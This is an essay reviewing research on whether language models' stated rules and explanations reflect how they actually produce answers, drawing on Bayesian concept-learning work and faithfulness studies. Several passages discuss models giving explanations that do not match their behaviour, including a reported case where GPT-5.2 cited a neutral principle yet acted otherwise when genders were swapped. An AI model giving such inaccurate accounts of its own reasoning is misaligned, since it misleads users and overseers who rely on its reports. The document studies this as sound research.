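Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, describe two ways individuals might produce the same group average. Under *probability matching*, each person keeps the full posterior distribution over rules and answers "yes" with the posterior predictive probability. Under *hypothesis sampling*, each person draws one or a few rules from the posterior and uses them to answer every question.

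We can tell these two possibilities apart by looking at several answers from the same person. Suppose 100 people have seen 16 and have to say yes or no to 24 and then to 10. If each person has drawn one of our two rules, about 12 hold "even numbers" and say yes to both, and the other 88 say no to both. If each person instead answers every question separately with a 12% chance of "yes", only one or two say yes to both, and about 21 say yes to one and no to the other. Each question gets about 12% "yes" in both cases, so answers to a single question can't distinguish them.

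Goodman and colleagues applied this reasoning to experiments in which people sort objects into categories. Their Rational Rules model describes each object by features that are either 0 or 1. A small grammar builds rules out of conditions such as "feature 1 is 0", joined by "and" and "or". The grammar also supplies the prior, because each step in building a rule lowers the rule's probability. A rule with four conditions can start out tens of thousands of times less probable than a rule with one. To allow for misleading examples, the model multiplies a rule's likelihood by e^(−b) for each example the rule gets wrong, so a larger b penalizes mistakes more heavily.

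In one well-known test, people learn to sort nine objects that have four features each. The rule "feature 1 is 0" sorts seven of the nine correctly, and a rule with four conditions sorts all nine. When b is 1, the model assigns a probability of 23% each to "feature 1 is 0" and "feature 3 is 0", and spreads the rest over other rules. When b is 6, the four-condition rule is the most probable, at only 6%. The model's averaged predictions closely matched the group's answers (R² = 0.98 with b at 1). If a single learner held all these beliefs at once, any one rule it stated would express only a small part of them.

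But individuals don't seem to hold all those beliefs at once. Earlier experimenters had recorded how each participant sorted seven new objects. A model that matches the group average for each object exactly, but treats the seven answers as independent, explained only 24% of the variation in how often each pattern of answers occurred. When Goodman and colleagues assumed that each participant drew one rule from the posterior and applied it with occasional slips, they explained 85%.

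This is good evidence that people apply one rule, or at most a few, but weaker evidence that the rules come from a Bayesian posterior, because an older model called RULEX did equally well, at 86%. RULEX builds rules and exceptions by simple heuristics and has more adjustable settings.

In their own experiment, Goodman and colleagues showed 47 students drawings of amoebas with seven two-valued features. The students saw three to six members of a species and two non-members, then sorted all 128 possible amoebas. One student's answers agreed with "feature 5 is 0" 97% of the time, although that rule gets one of the student's five training examples wrong. "Feature 1 is 1" gets all five right and had the highest probability under the model, but it agreed with only half of the student's answers.

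Anyone who explained this student's answers by finding the best rule for the examples would have named the wrong rule. A language model that answers first and states a rule afterwards could make the same mistake about its own answers.

Other students' rules were harder to identify. One student's answers agreed with a two-feature rule 88% of the time, and with four other rules between 74% and 84% of the time. Goodman and colleagues had to infer all the rules from the students' sorting, and people cannot always state a rule they follow.

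### Why one sample may be enough

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done* that drawing a single rule and acting on it is often the sensible way to make a decision.

Suppose a person has to choose between two options, and the better option is right with probability p. Someone who works out the full posterior always chooses the better option, and is right with probability p. Someone who draws one sample and follows it chooses the better option with probability p and the worse one with probability 1 − p. That person is right with probability

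p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.7, a single sample is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the full calculation. If all values of p between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, the full calculation is right 75% of the time on average, a single sample 67%, and a blind guess 50%. A single sample therefore achieves two thirds of the full calculation's improvement over guessing.

Each further sample improves a decision less than the one before, and takes time that the person could spend on the next decision. Vul and colleagues calculate that if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, and drawing a sample takes more than a tenth as long as acting on it, then one sample per decision is best.

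They also point to cases outside the laboratory. When people hear that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and guess its total baking time, the middle guess is close to what a Bayesian calculation gives. The individual guesses vary about as much as the baking times of real cakes do, as if each person had based their guess on one or two cakes.

Vul and colleagues quote critics who reply that a learner with two samples is not an approximate Bayesian, and that this is simply a different theory. Whatever the label, the difference between sampling and averaging matters for stated rules. If a person draws "powers of two", uses it to reject 24 and then reports it, the report is faithful, even if the person might have drawn "even numbers" on another day. If a learner instead averages over several rules, any single rule it states only partly describes how it reached its answer.

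A third possibility is that the learner draws one rule to answer with and draws again when asked for its rule. In the case with 16, the two draws will differ about 22% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12, using unrounded probabilities). Both are true samples of what the learner believes, but the stated rule played no part in the answer. The other 78% of the time the draws match, and an outside observer couldn't tell that there had been two. This is a worry for language models because they usually pick their words by random sampling. If a model gives its answer in one conversation and its rule in another, nothing keeps the two draws the same.

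### A language model that proposes the rules

Tenenbaum had to write down the kinds of hypotheses his learner could consider, and Goodman and colleagues had to write a grammar. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) instead has a language model propose the hypotheses in English. He wants to model human learning, so he tests how well the system predicts what people do.

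For the number game, an OpenAI model called Codex reads the examples and completes a sentence that begins "The number is". It does this many times, and the system discards duplicates. Codex then translates each sentence into Python, and a computer runs the program on every number from 1 to 100 to find out which ones the concept C contains. This gives the likelihood of an example X:

p(X | C) = (1 − ε) · 1[X ∈ C] / |C| + ε / 100

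The first part is the size principle again. The second part allows for a small probability ε that an example is a random number between 1 and 100, so a single stray example doesn't rule out a concept.

Ellis tried two priors. In the ready-made prior, a small language model scores how probable each sentence is as text. In the fitted prior, a program converts each sentence into 384 numbers that partly represent its meaning. Ellis then finds the weight for each number that brings the system's predictions closest to human ratings, without having to ask people what rule they have in mind.

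Ellis's system then gives each distinct sentence a weight proportional to p(C) · p(X | C). To predict whether people will think that 24 belongs, it adds up the weights of all the sentences whose programs accept 24. Andreas and colleagues' system, by contrast, kept only the description that fitted best.

With 50 to 100 proposals, the ready-made prior predicted people's ratings reasonably well and the fitted prior predicted them very closely. Ellis compared predictions only with ratings he had left out of the fitting. When Codex proposed concepts without seeing the examples, the predictions were poor, because there are too many possible concepts to find the right ones by chance. When GPT-4 was asked directly whether each number belonged, its judgments were quite unlike people's.

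Switching the hypotheses from English to Python also made the fit considerably worse, even with a fitted prior. English hypotheses end up as Python anyway, so the difference must lie in which concepts Codex proposes and which ones the prior favors. Asking a model to state its rule as code removes the risk of mistranslation, but on this evidence it may also change which rules the model comes up with. (Ellis's measure here is closeness to people, and a rule that people wouldn't think of may still be right.)

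The number game is a small test for a system with about 400 adjustable numbers, since the ratings are averages over eight people. Ellis's second experiment is much larger, using data that other researchers had collected from 1,596 people on 112 logical concepts. On each round, a participant saw one to five shapes of various sizes and colors and picked out the ones that were "wudsy", a made-up alien word. The participant then saw the correct answers. For some concepts, whether a shape was wudsy depended on the other shapes in view, just as being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there.

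GPT-4 proposed 100 rules per round, and the system weighed them together with all the rules from earlier rounds. It gave older rounds less weight to imitate forgetting. The system's predictions explained 81% of the variation in people's responses, far more than GPT-4 did on its own, and its accuracy was within 3% of people's accuracy. Another system, which searched formulas in a specially designed logical language, fitted people's responses slightly less well, even though it took about a billion search steps.

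The fitted prior was essential in this experiment because English has many ways to phrase the same logical rule, and the ready-made prior depended more on the phrasing than on the meaning.

Ellis also tested 16 new participants on two more concepts that the rival system's language could not express, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". His system correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two rounds. It predicted that they would need four rounds for the second, but they needed three.

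### Reading one sentence from a vote

Ellis calls his approach "manifestly interpretable" because it puts its hypotheses into words. To see what the system has learned, he looks at its most probable sentence at the end of a task. In one task the correct rule was "the largest shape, if it also happens to be blue". The system's most probable sentence was "the largest blue shape", and people's mistakes suggest that they inferred the same rule.

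Showing only the top sentence works well when that sentence has nearly all the weight, as "powers of two" does after four examples. Early in a task, the top sentence is still a real sample from the list, but it may account for only a small part of a prediction. The full explanation is then the whole list of sentences with their weights. Each program depends only on its sentence, so the list describes how the system reaches its predictions, provided that Codex translated the sentences correctly.

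The prompt also affects how many of its candidate hypotheses a model states. For the logical concepts, Ellis asked for ten different rules at once and found that this gave more varied rules, of the same quality, than asking repeatedly for one. Someone who wants to know what other hypotheses a model treats as plausible should probably ask for a list too, though the model won't necessarily weight them sensibly. Ellis's system computes the weights from the prior and the likelihood, not from GPT-4's own ratings of its rules.

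*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), a later paper by Piriyakulkij, Ellis and two colleagues, describes a system that plays a version of Zendo, a game in which players build small scenes to discover a secret rule. The system keeps a pool of rules in English, revises them as results come in, and chooses the experiments likely to be most informative. To match human players, it had to include fuzzy rules, which hold with some probability instead of always. A learner who believes that a rule usually holds may leave out the "usually" when stating it, which is another way a stated rule can mislead.

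### Passing the test is a crude kind of weight

Wang and colleagues, whose pipeline tests hypotheses by turning them into programs, took inspiration from the same psychology. They remark that their method approximates importance sampling if programs that pass the tests nearly always generalize.

Importance sampling is a way to estimate an average over a distribution that is hard to draw from. One draws from an easier distribution and corrects for the difference with weights. In Ellis's notation the weight of a concept is

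p(C) · p(X | C) / q(C | X)

where q(C | X) is the probability that the language model proposes C after reading the examples. Dividing by q stops a concept from gaining influence merely because the language model likes to mention it. GPT-4 did not reveal these probabilities, so Ellis left q out and counted each distinct sentence once. On the number game, where Codex did make the full calculation possible, the shortcut fitted people's ratings at least as well.

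The weights in Wang and colleagues' pipeline are cruder than this, because a program either passes or fails. That did little harm on the 2023 puzzles, but it would do a lot of harm in the number game, where "even numbers" and "powers of two" both pass on 16, 8, 2 and 64. When Tenenbaum used pass-or-fail likelihoods in his model, it explained 74% of the variation in ratings, compared with 91% for the full model.

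Even the size principle does not help with tasks like the opening list task. Each example pairs an input with an output, and each rule gives exactly one output for any input. Every rule that reproduces the three examples therefore has the same likelihood, so only the prior can distinguish "take the first item" from "take the first item if it is greater than five, and otherwise the smallest".

Suppose a learner assigns 90% probability to the short rule and 10% to the long one. For [4,2,9], the short rule outputs 4 and the long rule outputs 2, so the learner assigns 90% to 4 and 10% to 2. If the learner then states one rule, the statement doesn't include the 90%, even though on this account that probability is the only reason the learner prefers 4.

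### What is computed and how

One objection is that a good Bayesian fit describes a learner's predictions but doesn't explain how the learner arrives at them, which is our question. Psychologists, following the vision scientist David Marr, place the description at the computational level of analysis and the explanation at the algorithmic level.

A learner can make perfectly Bayesian predictions without considering any hypotheses. Suppose one learner starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule after each flip, and averages over all the biases to predict the next flip. After 3 heads in 4 flips, it gives heads a probability of 4/6. A second learner counts the heads, adds one, and divides by the number of flips plus two. It also gets 4/6, and the two will agree after any sequence of flips. The second learner never considers a hypothesis about the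 coin, so if it said "the coin favors heads", that statement would not be a sample from anything it had computed.

Tenenbaum accepts the limitation. He suggests reading his theory as a computational-level account and thinks the brain may have separate circuits for applying rules and judging similarity. Each would approximate the Bayesian answer in the cases that suit it. If so, a player who has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 may well be applying just one rule.

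Ellis goes further and offers what he calls a rational process model, which specifies particular steps: propose a limited number of concepts, check each against the examples, and weigh the results by a prior. He points out that 50 to 100 proposals are enough to match an average over eight people, and infers that each person might need only a couple of dozen, which is far more believable than Tenenbaum's 5,083.

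This is a reasonable reply, but the evidence for it is still mostly that a system with a plausible number of steps predicts the averages, which doesn't show that people take those steps. The individual answer patterns reported by Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person has one rule, or a few, by the end of learning. Both accounts could be right if people consider a couple of dozen rules and keep one, but we can't tell from Ellis's averages whether they do.

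Ellis also admits that his model doesn't explain how the proposals come about. He needs only a source of guesses that is sometimes right, so he uses a language model as a stand-in, though its inner workings may differ greatly from a person's. This is a modest gap in a theory of human learning, but it means the theory can't tell us whether a language model's stated rules reflect how it reaches its answers, because the language model is the part Ellis leaves unexplained.

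The checking, weighing and averaging all happen outside Codex and GPT-4. Ellis concludes that a language model on its own is not an effective inductive reasoner and needs the Bayesian procedure to make it less erratic. His results show that one can build a Bayesian learner from a language model's guesses, but not that the model was already one.

### Are language models' own predictions Bayesian?

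In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model learns from examples in its prompt by inferring the hidden concept they share. The model would learn to do this in training, because continuing a document well requires inferring what kind of document it is. Its prediction would then be an average of the predictions under each possible concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt (the posterior predictive).

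Xie and colleagues proved that this can happen when the training text comes from a simple family of random processes. They also trained small networks on artificial text of that kind and found that the networks learned from examples in the prompt. This shows how Bayesian behavior could arise, but large models train on much less tidy text.

Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner cannot expect its predictions to rise or fall on average as it sees more examples. Suppose a learner has seen 16 and gives 24 a probability of 12%. The next example may raise or lower that probability, but the average over all possible next examples, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is, must still be 12%. This is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues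 had language models generate further data from their own predictions, and found that the models violated this property. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Later results give the idea more support, at least as an approximation. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often start with skewed expectations about a coin but, after seeing enough flips, update roughly according to Bayes' rule, and that most of the remaining error comes from the poor starting point. The two findings need not conflict, because a learner can update sensibly from a bad prior and still fail a strict test of consistency elsewhere.

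These experiments measure predictions, not stated rules, and the coin-counting learner shows that Bayesian predictions reveal little about the process that produces them. Calling a stated rule a sample from a model's beliefs also assumes that the model has a single set of beliefs, which Falck and colleagues' result calls into question. If a model's predictions drift when it only continues its own data, it may state a rule from one set of beliefs and answer from another.

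## The view that stated rules are good evidence of how the answer was reached

People who hold the practical view claim that stated rules usually match what models do, so a reader can learn something about a model from the rules it states. They treat a stated rule like a falling barometer, which is good evidence of a coming storm but doesn't cause it. They don't claim that the rule produced the answer, or that the model considered no other rule.

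### Rules and grids on ConceptARC

The most direct evidence comes from tests on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles in the style of ARC. Each puzzle centers on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and the designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In one version the models saw each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, one for each color, and in the other they saw it as a picture.

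Each model had to return a rule and then an output grid in a single reply. But these models reason at length before they reply, so a model may have settled on its grid before it wrote the rule.

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule works on the examples and uses the concept the designers intended. A *correct-unintended* rule also works on the examples but uses something else. An *incorrect* rule fails on the examples.

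In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude Sonnet 4 stated. o3 stated an incorrect rule, to remove all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit all the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stands for each shape's color, and removing the first two. This fits every example, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and numbering the colors differently could change which shapes the rule removes. Beger and colleagues classed the rule as correct-unintended, and Gemini's output grid was wrong.

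The table below gives the results for models that could reason for a moderate time and run Python. The last three columns cover only tasks with a correct grid, and the models' figures in those columns are for the text version.

| | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct-intended rule | Correct-unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
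| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The percentages for people exclude the 19% of rules that nobody could classify. o3 did slightly better with text than people did with images, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

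The practical view depends more on whether the grid followed the stated rule than on whether the rule was right. Beger and colleagues report that the grid followed the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. With text, the figures were 98.1% for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude, and with images they ranged from 93.6% to 97.4%. One member of the team judged whether each rule accurately described the model's grid, and the group discussed the ambiguous cases. They left out tasks with a missing or badly formatted grid, or with an unclear rule.

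The judges seem to have been lenient with images. Gemini stated a correct-intended rule in 23.5% of the image tasks but produced a correct grid in only 5.8%. Applying a correct rule correctly gives the correct grid, so in at least 17.7% of the tasks Gemini's grid can't have followed strictly from its rule. Yet its alignment score is 93.6%. Unless the excluded tasks explain the difference, the judges must have accepted many grids that were wrong because Gemini had misread the image. The judges found such errors in 77.3% of Gemini's image tasks.

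Forgiving these errors is reasonable if we want to know what the model was trying to do. But a judge who excuses a mismatch as a misreading has to guess the model's aim, which the check was supposed to provide evidence about. The results from text inputs deserve more weight because those models had no picture to misread.

### Why would a model make up a bad rule?

When a model states a sensible rule and produces a correct grid, that is fairly weak evidence that it used the rule, since it could have reached the grid in many ways. Rules like Gemini's are stronger evidence. If a model had found its grids by some other process and then made up a rule to satisfy the reader, we would expect a respectable rule, such as removing the top and bottom objects. A rule based on the numerical order of the color codes would be an odd thing to invent, so a model that states such an unflattering shortcut is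 probably reporting something it used.

We can test this argument by checking whether o3 gets more grids wrong when it states an unintended rule. Such a rule fits the examples partly by luck, so if o3 uses it, the answer should often be wrong.

On text tasks, o3 got the grid right more often when it stated a correct-intended rule than when it stated a correct-unintended one. It got 264 of about 275 grids right (96%) with a correct-intended rule, and 76 of about 137 (55%) with a correct-unintended rule. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Beger and colleagues report.

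Hard puzzles might lead to both odd rules and wrong grids, so the gap alone doesn't show that o3 used the rules it stated. The 61 wrong grids that came with correct-unintended rules are better evidence. An alignment score of 98.1% means that o3's grid departed from its stated rule in only about nine text tasks in total. Even if all nine were among those 61, around 50 of the wrong grids would still match o3's odd rule. A grid can be wrong in many ways, so a process unrelated to the stated rule would be unlikely to keep producing the particular mistake that follows from it.

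Beger and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether models exploit the digits. They gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC evaluation puzzles with symbols in place of digits, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%.

This fits the idea that models use numerical shortcuts, but it is weak evidence that o3 and Gemini used the rules they stated. GPT-5.2 is a different model, and Beger and colleagues report only its accuracy, not its rules. A model that has seen many puzzles written in digits may also read digits more reliably than punctuation. A sharper test would be to renumber the colors in puzzles where a model stated a rule about color codes, and check whether its grid changes as the rule predicts.

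The argument from unflattering rules assumes that the model had a more respectable rule to state. But a model given a table of digits may have no information that the digits are arbitrary. Sorting by value may then be the best rule available to it, in which case stating that rule would not be evidence of candor.

The argument also doesn't apply to the reasonable-sounding rules, which accompany most of the correct grids. We would expect a model to state "remove the top and bottom objects" if it used this rule, but also if it had learned which explanations people like.

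### Would the model state the same rule again?

A stated rule is weak evidence of how a model generally works if the model would state a different one on the next attempt. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The rule fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the grids. o3's answers were steadier, with all three correct or all three wrong for 81% of the grids. Either o3 reached some of its answers by different methods or it described the same method in different ways, and the repeated runs don't show which.

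Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) check this more directly in *Failing to Falsify*, using a task adapted from one that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The model is given three numbers that satisfy a hidden rule, such as "all odd". It states a guess at the rule, proposes three more numbers, is told whether they satisfy the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds.

Jhaveri and colleagues treated each announced rule as the model's current hypothesis. To check this assumption, they took 100 announcements by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had the model answer ten more times from the same point in each conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each new rule agreed with the original. On average, 81.6% of the new rules did, and 88 of the 100 original rules agreed with the majority of their new ones.

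This measures how consistently a model states the same rule, not whether it used that rule to reach its answer. A model that copied the output of the nearest example but always stated "take the first item" would score 100%, while a learner that drew a rule from its beliefs and reported it faithfully would score lower. In the number game, two reports from such a learner that had seen only 16 would match about 78% of the time, which is close to Qwen3-8B's average. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that an announcement generally reflects the model's dominant hypothesis, but the figures would look the same for a model that had a dominant way of describing things, regardless of how it reached its answers.

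Jhaveri and colleagues also found that for every 100 triples Qwen3-8B proposed that fit its announced rule, it proposed only about 15 that contradicted it. They count this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The result also suggests that the announced rule has some connection with what the model does next. The connection may be loose, though, because a triple that merely resembles the earlier ones will often fit the announced rule too.

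### Succeeding without the rule

If models solve inductive tasks by finding the rule, models that can state the rule should be better at the tasks. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Hero's Journey*, a set of eight tasks in a text adventure. In four of them, the model reads accounts of earlier warriors who each defeated a guardian with a weapon. An unstated rule determines the right weapon from the guardian's class and role. The model then has to buy a weapon, travel to a new guardian and defeat it. In the other four tasks, the hidden rule determines which extra steps to take and in what order.

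Because a model could also succeed by trying every weapon, Zheng and colleagues reward quick success. If trying everything would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With five possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.17, and on the fifth 0. (The paper's worked example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which doesn't follow from this formula.) The efficient success score is the average efficiency of successful attempts multiplied by the share of tasks solved.

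The other score, rule verbalization, measures how well the model describes the rule in its own words after reading the same accounts. Another language model compares the description with the true rule and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points, which Zheng and colleagues rescale to 0–1. The judging model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

Across six models and eight tasks, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54. For people it was 0.85, though only seven took part. The models' correlation was only 0.36 on the tasks about steps and their order.

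Several models succeeded without being able to state the rule. In one task, the guardian's class determines the weapon unless the guardian has one particular role, which always calls for the same weapon. Gemini-3.1-Flash had an efficient success score of 0.60 on this task and a rule score of 0. Conversely, on one of the tasks about steps, GPT-OSS-120B had a rule score of 0.42 but an efficient success score of only 0.03.

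Zheng and colleagues think copying explains some of the success without a rule. They varied how many informative accounts the models saw in a task where a guardian's class decides whether the guardian's role determines the weapon's size or color. Success peaked when there were too few accounts to work out the rule, then declined as they added more. With few accounts, the models have seen only a few weapons, so copying one at random is fairly likely to succeed.

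Guessing may also explain some of the results. An agent that tried the six possible weapons for this task in random order would have an average efficiency of about 0.29, and the six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully rule out trial and error.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a model that succeeds has found the rule. They are weaker evidence against the view that stated rules show how a model reached its answer, because the verbalization score measures whether a rule is correct, not whether the model used it. A model that stated "use a weapon that appears in the accounts" and followed that rule would score 0 even though its description was faithful. Zheng and colleagues also asked for the rule separately from the adventure, so the correlation is between two abilities and doesn't connect a particular rule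 to a particular answer.

### A common cause

A stated rule and an output may agree because they have a common cause, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer and brings a storm. On ConceptARC, the models reasoned before writing either the rule or the grid, so that reasoning could have produced both. The rule and the grid would then agree closely even if the grid didn't depend on the written rule.

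How serious this objection is depends on what the common cause is. Suppose Gemini's reasoning settled on sorting by size and color code, and Gemini then wrote down that rule and a matching grid. The stated rule would be faithful even though it didn't cause the grid. But suppose Gemini produced the grid because the examples resembled a familiar puzzle, and separately produced the kind of sentence people write about such puzzles. The sentence would be no evidence of how Gemini got the grid.

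A high rate of agreement is consistent with both explanations. The wrong grids that match odd rules support the first, since two separate processes would rarely make the same mistake. Testing whether the grid depends on the written rule requires changing the rule while keeping everything else the same.

Defenders of the practical view can reply that users may not need to know what role a stated rule plays in the model's computation. A sailor who wants to avoid storms can rely on a barometer without caring why its readings predict them. Similarly, someone who wants to know what a model will do with the next case needs only a stated rule that predicts it.

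### Predicting the next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested this directly by measuring *counterfactual simulatability*, the degree to which an explanation of one answer lets an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. It proposed two measures, generality and precision. An explanation is general if it lets the observer predict answers to many different inputs, and precise if those predictions are right. For example, "take the first item" is very general because it yields a prediction for any list, but it is not precise if the model is copying the nearest example.

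*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports that in early experiments, from 2023, people found the explanations very convincing, but there was no correlation between how convincing the explanations were and how well they supported predictions. It also criticizes the method because an observer may predict the answer from general knowledge and ignore the explanation.

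Later experiments deal with this problem by having the observer predict twice. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer P first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and a new input x′, and predicts P(x, y, x′). It then also sees the explanation e and predicts P(x, y, e, x′), so any improvement is due to the explanation.

The best evidence for the practical view comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgments about cases and explain them. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in at most two features, such as a patient of a different age. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 such pairs and measured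 how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, is 30% of the possible improvement. The explanations helped for every model, giving between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Accuracy rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger. A model's own explanation therefore contains information about that model beyond a sensible account of the case. This rules out the version of the common-cause objection in which the explanation reflects only the question and the answer. But the result doesn't show that the explanation describes the computation, since a model's general habits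 could shape both its answers and its explanations.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. This is the reverse of the case with Gemini's color codes, because here the model stated a respectable principle and then didn't act on it.

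But such cases were not typical of the misleading explanations. When models predicted a person's income, changing the person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex or race made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly described their use of relevant features inaccurately, rather than hiding a bias.

It is less clear that explanations help people predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 participants predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Language models that made the same kind of prediction improved more, by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for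 a weak one. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so the gains they found may not carry over to people.

Hong and Roth also compared reasoning that GPT-4 and two other models wrote before answering with justifications the models wrote afterwards. The justifications helped the language-model predictors slightly more, although text written after an answer can't have caused it. This supports the claim that text can help predict an answer without having caused it, but it also means that successful prediction can't show how the model reached its answer.

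People did best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, and dropped a correct prediction. Participants' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, while their accuracy rose by only two percentage points.

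## The view that the stated rule and the answer come from separate processes

On the fourth view, a language model's stated rule and its answer often agree without either depending on the other. The model has learned to continue a series of examples with a fitting output, and it has also learned what people write when asked for a rule. Both abilities work from the same examples and both often succeed, so the rule and the answer often match.

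In an extreme version of this view, a model's stated rule would be no more informative about its answer than another model's rule. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predict its answers better than another model's explanations do, which counts against this version. A milder version is only that the model does not get its answer by applying the rule it states.

If the milder version is right, models should sometimes state a good rule but fail to apply it, and sometimes answer correctly without being able to state a rule that works. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 found both. Their scores are now out of date, but the arguments about what the results show are still current.

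### Rules that GPT-4 wrote and could not apply

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose and revise rules, which a parser or a program then applied. They also had GPT-4 apply the rules itself, giving it a rule it had written and one new input, without the examples, and asking for the output.

| | New cases right, parser or program | New cases right, GPT-4 | Tasks fully solved, parser or program | Tasks fully solved, GPT-4 |
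|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects switch on a light (ACRE) | 82.5% | 77.8% | 59% | 47% |
| Invented words and colors (MiniSCAN) | 93.3% | 67.6% | 85% | 0% |
| List Functions | 71.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| 5x5 grids (MiniARC) | 18.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did worse than the parser or program on all four, and it didn't fully solve any of the MiniSCAN tasks. Neither asking it to think step by step nor taking a majority vote among five answers helped. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can propose good rules without understanding them.

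The main reply is that people make slips too. Someone who adds forty numbers by hand and gets the wrong total was still adding, so a model's failure to carry out a rule is not evidence that it was following a different one. Qiu and colleagues grant that nobody should expect a language model to match a parser, but they think the gap is too large to dismiss.

On MiniSCAN, the gap looks larger than it is because of the way they count. A task counts as solved only if all ten new phrases are right. If GPT-4 gets each phrase right with probability 0.676, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with probability

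0.676¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

We would therefore expect about two solved tasks in a hundred, and zero is not far from two. The fall from 93% to 68% of phrases is still large, but a reader who understood the grammar and often lost count of the repetitions could produce it. In an earlier study that Qiu and colleagues cite, people averaged about 80% on this kind of task, and the weakest got about 65%. (The people also had to work out the grammar, so the comparison is rough.)

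*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) asks Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. It also tells the model to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This procedure improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The rule is so simple that the model probably didn't fail because it misunderstood what "all positive" means.

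I think the reply defeats the MiniSCAN result as evidence for separate processes.

It doesn't show that GPT-4 was following its rule, though. To tell whether GPT-4 slipped while applying the rule or used a different process, we would have to look at its mistakes. Slips should become more common as the number of steps grows, while a different process should produce mistakes that follow from how that process works. Qiu and colleagues report how often GPT-4 was right, which isn't enough to distinguish the two.

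The reply also doesn't explain how a model can answer correctly without the right rule, since it covers only cases where a model has the right rule but answers incorrectly.

### Right answers without a right rule

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested that second case. Its rules change short lists of digits by adding entries, copying them, swapping them, replacing them with a constant, or multiplying and adding. One rule turns [A,B,C] into [B+C, B+C, C]. The model usually sees five examples, then states the rule in response to one prompt and gives the output for a new list in response to a separate prompt. Other versions present the same rules as trades between people, Python functions or strings of letters.

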